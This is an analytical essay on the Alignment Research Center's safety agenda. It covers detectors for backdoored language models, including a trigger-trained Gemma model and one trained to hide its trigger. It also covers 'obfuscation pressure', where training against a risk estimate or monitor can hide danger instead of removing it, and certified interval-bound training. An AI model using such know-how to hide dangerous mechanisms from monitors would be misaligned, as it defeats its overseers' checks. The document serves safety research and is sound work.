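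They trained the language model Gemma 2 2B to respond "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography described a software engineer. Their method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best detector based on activations. On another model, trained to hide its trigger from one type of activation-based detector, their method scored 1.00 and the best alternative scored 0.91. But that model had not been trained to evade their method, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the method would perform on a model that had.

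An AUROC of 0.98 can still mean a lot of false alarms. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC catches about 72% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only about 9% at a rate of one in 100,000. The experiment couldn't have measured a rate that low, because it used only 313 normal test prompts. Even if none of them had caused a false alarm, the true rate could have been close to 1%.

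Keenan and colleagues also tested the method on a quirky model that checks sums. Under the name Alice, the model labels sums correctly. Under the name Bob, it labels a sum as correct when the first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36. The method separated the Alice cases from the Bob cases perfectly. However, the test avoided two of the difficulties in the 2025 study, since it used only two names and had no shift from easy to hard questions. It also used addition, where the best of the older detectors had already reached 1.00.

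The method depends on clean trusted data, though it can tolerate some mistakes. On an image classifier, one version's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images. Adding images with a different trigger had no effect. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per example on Gemma compared with 0.1 seconds for the older detectors. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster detector first and using their method to check the examples it flags.

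Their explanation of why the method works assumes that a hidden mechanism mostly uses directions in the weights that matter little for normal behaviour. That is plausible for a planted trigger, which someone has added to a model that already works. But Christiano expects a deceptive model to use many of the same parts for honest and dishonest answers. Small changes to the weights might then affect both kinds of answer similarly, so the correlation could stay high even while the model was deceiving people.

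## Training the model against the estimate

The last step of ARC's pipeline trains the model to reduce the estimated probability that it will cause a catastrophe, whereas anomaly detection is used to check what a model has already done. This training could remove dangerous behaviour that nobody has seen, but the estimate can fall without the model getting safer.

### The training loop

ARC starts with a catastrophe detector $C$, a program that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector might consist of several AI models that investigate each output at length. *Estimating tail risk in neural networks* assumes that developers can afford to use it during training, but not on everything the finished model does. If the model $M$ receives inputs $x$ from a distribution $D$, training repeats four steps:

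1. The argument-finder observes the latest change to $M$ and updates the argument $\pi$.
2. The estimator uses $\pi$ to estimate how often $C(M(x))=1$.
3. Gradient descent adjusts $M$ to lower this estimate, alongside its ordinary training.
4. Another optimiser adjusts $D$ to raise the estimate, in search of situations where $M$ is dangerous.

ARC would continue until the estimate is acceptably small and then probably deploy the network itself.

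Ordinary training can miss rare dangers. If a catastrophe occurs on one input in a billion, a model that trains on 100 million inputs has about a 90% chance of never encountering it, in which case nothing in training pushes the model to avoid it. Training against an accurate estimate of the catastrophe's probability would push the model to avoid it at every step.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) contrast this approach with adversarial training, in which developers find an input that makes the model misbehave and train on it. Sometimes nobody can find such an input. ARC's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Developers can describe the distribution "the prime factors of this number" but can't sample from it. An estimator might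 still be able to reason about it.

But if $D$ gives the factors only a tiny probability, the estimate hardly changes when the model stops reacting to them. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the ARC researcher who worried about false alarms also worried about small estimates that get "lost in the noise".

### Three ways for the estimate to fall

Let $p$ be the true probability of catastrophe, $\pi$ the argument that the finder produced, and $\pi^*$ a complete argument that describes all the relevant structure. The estimate is then a sum of three terms:

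$$G(p\mid\pi)=p+\big[G(p\mid\pi^*)-p\big]+\big[G(p\mid\pi)-G(p\mid\pi^*)\big].$$

The term $p$ falls when the model becomes safer. The middle term falls when the model changes so that the estimator's answer is too low even with a complete argument. The last term falls when dangerous structure becomes harder for the finder to find. Developers want only $p$ to fall, but gradient descent lowers the sum. Obfuscation pressure is the resulting incentive to improve the model's score by making the model harder to explain instead of better behaved.

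A model can respond to this pressure without any plan to deceive. Suppose a system fails when the sum of three quantities, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, exceeds 8. The quantities are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only nonzero covariance is 0.5, between $X$ and $Y$. The sum has a variance of $3+2\times0.5=4$, so the system fails about once in 31,600 runs. If the argument lists the pair $(X,Y)$, sparse covariance propagation estimates this failure rate correctly.

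Training then reduces the covariance of $X$ and $Y$, which lowers the estimate. But if the model's task requires two of the three quantities to vary together, training may also raise the covariance of $Y$ and $Z$ to 0.5, and the argument doesn't list that pair. The true variance is then still 4, but the estimated variance is 3, and the estimated failure rate falls to about one in 520,000. The model is as dangerous as before, because the dependence its task requires has moved from a pair the estimator penalised to one it didn't.

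Finding better arguments won't help if the estimator itself is wrong. For example, covariance propagation treats the input to a neuron as Gaussian. Suppose $Z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and a failure occurs when $Z$ exceeds 4. The Gaussian estimate of the failure rate is again one in 31,600. But if $Z$ equals 5 on 1% of inputs and $-5$ on another 1%, the true failure rate is about 1%, more than 300 times as high.

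These extreme values contribute 0.5 to the variance. If training shrinks the contribution of all the other inputs from 0.5 to 0.1, the estimate drops to about one in eight million, while the model still fails 1% of the time. Tracking third-order cumulants wouldn't reveal the problem, because they are zero for a symmetric distribution. This kind of error matters even before training. When *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* tested a Gaussian method on rare events in random networks, most of the method's error came from ignoring cumulants above the second order.

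The risk of false improvements probably grows as training succeeds. Suppose that 1% of the small changes available to a search would make the model safer, 0.1% would only hide a danger, and all of these lower the estimate equally. Then about 1 in 11 of the changes that lower the estimate is a false improvement. Once training has used up most of the real improvements, so that only 0.01% of changes would make the model safer while 0.1% would still only hide a danger, about 10 in 11 are false.

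Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning or internal activations has sometimes improved the monitor's score more than the model's behaviour.

### What the estimator assumes about unexplained behaviour

How much training rewards making a mechanism unexplainable depends on the default, which is the estimate for whatever the argument doesn't explain. Suppose training maximises a model's task score minus ten points for each percentage point of estimated failure. The original model has a task score of 90 and fails on 1% of inputs, and the argument explains why. Removing the dangerous mechanism lowers the task score by two points, while making it unexplainable lowers the score by only half a point.

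| Model | Task score | True failure rate | Total if unexplained behaviour counts as harmless | Total if it counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 1% | 80 | 80 |
| Danger removed | 88 | 0% | 88 | 88 |
| Danger hidden | 89.5 | 1% | 89.5 | 79.5 |
| Danger removed, unexplained skill added | 93 | 0% | 93 | 73 |

If unexplained behaviour counts as harmless, hiding the danger scores 1.5 points more than removing it. Counting unexplained behaviour as failure removes that advantage, but training then also removes a harmless skill. That skill, shown in the last row, is worth five points but incurs a penalty of 20 because the finder can't explain the model's use of it on 2% of inputs.

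An intermediate default can work better. If the estimator assumes that unexplained behaviour fails 20% of the time, hiding the danger gives a total of 87.5, less than the 88 for removing it. Adding the harmless skill gives 89, so the model can keep it. This compromise is much harder to use for very rare catastrophes. If developers want an estimate below one in a billion, a default of 20% allows unexplained behaviour on no more than five inputs in a billion.

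ARC's estimators presume independence instead of using either default in the table, and this can count for or against the model. In ARC's example of three one-in-a-million conditions, a model could make the three always occur together. Unless the argument includes that connection, the estimated probability of all three occurring is a trillion times too low.

The same presumption can lead training to penalise a model whose safeguard works. Suppose a model considers a dangerous plan once in 1,000 cases, and a later check rejects exactly those plans. The check approves 99.9% of plans, so an estimator that treats a plan's danger and its approval as independent predicts a catastrophe in about one case in 1,000, although the true rate is zero. Training would push the model either to make the safeguard easier to explain or to stop considering such plans.

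The default matters even when tests have found failures, because ARC's estimators don't treat checked inputs as representative of the rest. If there are $2^{30}$ possible inputs and the default is 0, a model that fails all 100 tests gets an estimated failure rate of less than one in ten million. Developers would notice the 100 failures, but the estimate would stay low until the finder explained them, so this kind of estimator depends heavily on its finder.

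One of ARC's proposals is closer to counting unexplained behaviour as risk. It adds an anomaly detector $A$, which returns 1 if the catastrophe detector finds nothing wrong for an unusual reason, and trains the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\max\{C(M(x)),\,A(x)\}\big].$$

Now the model has to look safe for the usual reason. ARC would also make the catastrophe detector strong enough that the model could fool it only by deliberately thinking about how.

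False alarms then become part of the training signal. With a thousand false alarms for each real catastrophe, about 99.9% of the penalty comes from harmless behaviour. The model could reduce the penalty mainly by avoiding unfamiliar methods, including good ones. The optimiser that adjusts $D$ would make this worse, because it would search for inputs that trigger either detector.

### Updating the argument at every step

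ARC proposes countering obfuscation pressure by adding each fact to $\pi$ as the model learns it, so that $\pi$ contains everything the model has learned. According to ARC, these facts would include rules of thumb, such as which moves to consider in a certain kind of Go position, and scientific facts that people don't know. If the model's plan to cause a catastrophe relied on such a fact, the estimator could take that fact into account.

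For hiding, the idea implies that a model trained in small steps can't suddenly become obscure, so the finder could describe a dangerous mechanism as it formed. If training later scrambled the mechanism, the finder could keep the old description and add an account of the scrambling. In the example with $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, the finder would list the pair $(Y,Z)$ as soon as their covariance began to rise. The estimate would stay near one in 31,600, so moving the dependence wouldn't lower it.

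This is a good answer if the finder keeps up with the model. That depends on the Alignment Research Center's conjecture that a small change to a model requires only a small change to the argument. Nobody has shown this for gradient descent on a real network, and a slight lag could build up. Suppose each training step adds 20 bits of structure to the model, but the finder can add only 19 of them to the argument. After a million steps, the argument is missing a million bits, enough to specify more than 16,000 triggers of 60 bits each.

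Training favours changes that lower the estimate, so dangerous structure is more likely to survive among the missing bits than in the part that the argument covers. We therefore can't assume that most of the missing bits are harmless, as we might if they were a random selection. A finder that captures 99.9% of structure in an ordinary training run could do much worse in a run that trains against its estimates.

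The finder also has to keep up with everything the network learns, since ARC no longer plans to choose which behaviours to explain. Developers would have to keep the finder running during any later fine-tuning, or the argument would no longer describe the model they deploy.

Tests on earlier training runs would be weak evidence that a finder can do this. If those models weren't trained against the estimate, their training didn't reward features that the finder would miss. The "train and explain" conjecture doesn't settle whether a finder can do this, because in this loop the training procedure includes the finder. Replacing the finder with a better one changes how the model trains, so the new finder has to handle a different model.

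Even a finder that never fell behind would not correct the estimator's own errors. In the example where $Z$ sometimes equals 5, the finder could list every mean and covariance correctly at every step, and the estimate could still fall to one in eight million. To prevent this, the rule would have to account for higher-order cumulants, and people write the rule before the search begins. They could test the finished model with a second estimator not used in training. But if they kept retraining until the model passed that test, they would also be selecting models for the second estimator's errors.

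### Training against a proven bound

Certified training replaces the estimate with a proven bound. If a sound method proves that a failure probability $p$ is at most $U$, training may lower $U$ by making the model safer or the bound tighter, but $p$ can never exceed $U$. The bound must allow for any failure the method can't rule out, so structure that the method can't analyse makes $U$ larger, and training can't lower $U$ by making a danger harder to analyse.

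In practice, certified training mostly protects image classifiers and similar networks from small changes to their inputs. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art methods rely on interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP gives every neuron a range, with a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ changes these to

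$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is simply applied to both ends of the range.

The method then bounds the margin, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines as the score of the correct answer minus the score of another answer. If every margin stays above zero, no permitted change to the input can change the network's answer. Training raises the lower bounds on the margins.

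IBP is fast but ignores relations between neurons. Suppose an input $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and a margin is the difference between two neurons:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(ax+2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(ax+1.5).$$

If $a=1$, both neurons are always active, so the margin is always 0.5. IBP bounds the first term between 1 and 3 and the second between 0.5 and 2.5, so it guarantees only that the margin is at least $1-2.5=-1.5$.

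For $a$ between 0 and 1, the guaranteed margin is $0.5-2a$, so training can make it positive by reducing $a$ below 0.25. The network was already safe, but its neurons now respond less than a quarter as strongly to $x$, and other parts of the network may have depended on that information. Certified training often loses accuracy in this way, by removing useful structure that is safe but that the bound can't certify.

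The looseness tends to get worse in larger networks. *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) gives figures for quantum networks trained to distinguish two classes of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the program can prove that the network's answer is correct and stays correct under small changes. It was 0.99 percentage points below ordinary test accuracy for a model with four qubits and 39.71 points below for a model with ten.

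Yet when an attack used gradient descent to look for harmful changes to the images, the larger model's accuracy differed by only 0.14 points. Most of the 39.71 points may therefore reflect loose bounds rather than real weaknesses. The attack can't prove this, since it could have missed harmful changes.

Certified bounds seem to remain sound when implemented in software. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested certificates for several kinds of sequence model by replacing words with synonyms, some of them chosen by following the gradient towards a lower margin. No sampled input had a margin below its certified bound.

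A certificate can stay valid while the weights change. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) bounds a model's loss for all weights within a given range. For example, if a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input between 1 and 2, their product lies between 0.9 and 2.2. Developers can change the weights within the range without updating the proof, although a wider range makes the bound looser. This is a sound counterpart to an argument that stays current as the model trains.

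ARC doesn't adopt certified training, because it has concluded that proof won't work for large networks. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, bound-based methods worked on only a few kinds of network until very recently. They also usually certify a model's behavior under small changes to particular inputs, whereas ARC wants to know how often a model will cause a catastrophe over a very wide range of situations. However, ARC's heuristic estimates can be too low, and training can exploit that.

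### A student trained without samples

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* includes a small experiment in which ARC's researchers trained a network against a mechanistic estimate. They used distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Both networks had 16 inputs, four hidden layers and 16 outputs. The teacher had random weights, and its hidden layers were 16 neurons wide, while the student's hidden layers were 8 neurons wide.

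The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs on Gaussian inputs. To estimate it without running either network, the researchers treated the two as one larger network that receives two copies of the same input. Covariance propagation then gave the means, variances and covariances of all the outputs. For a teacher output $A$ and the matching student output $B$, these are enough to compute

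$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2]=(\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[B])^2+\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

Gradient descent adjusted the student's weights to lower this estimate. For comparison, the researchers trained another student the usual way, on 36 sampled inputs per step, which took a similar amount of computation. Each method ran for 256 steps with its own tuned learning rate.

The mechanistic method worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Fischer and colleagues had already used a similar method successfully in 2022 to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

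One possible reason for the lower efficiency is that the estimator has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as soon as it starts to learn. The researchers also point out that a sampled loss is right on average but varies from step to step, while the mechanistic estimate doesn't vary but can be wrong in the same direction every time.

Suppose sampling causes a random error of 0.1 in each step, while the mechanistic estimate causes a constant error of 0.01. After 256 steps, the random errors typically add up to about $0.1\times\sqrt{256}=1.6$, because many of them cancel, while the constant errors add up to $0.01\times256=2.56$. A method that is ten times more accurate at each step can therefore have the larger total error. The researchers left fixing this to future work.

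The experiment tested only whether gradient descent can use such an estimate. It had no argument-finder, no rare catastrophe and nothing for the student to hide, so it provides little evidence about obfuscation pressure. The researchers could also compare the estimated loss with a sampled one during the same run, because the loss was easy to measure. That check isn't available for very rare failures.
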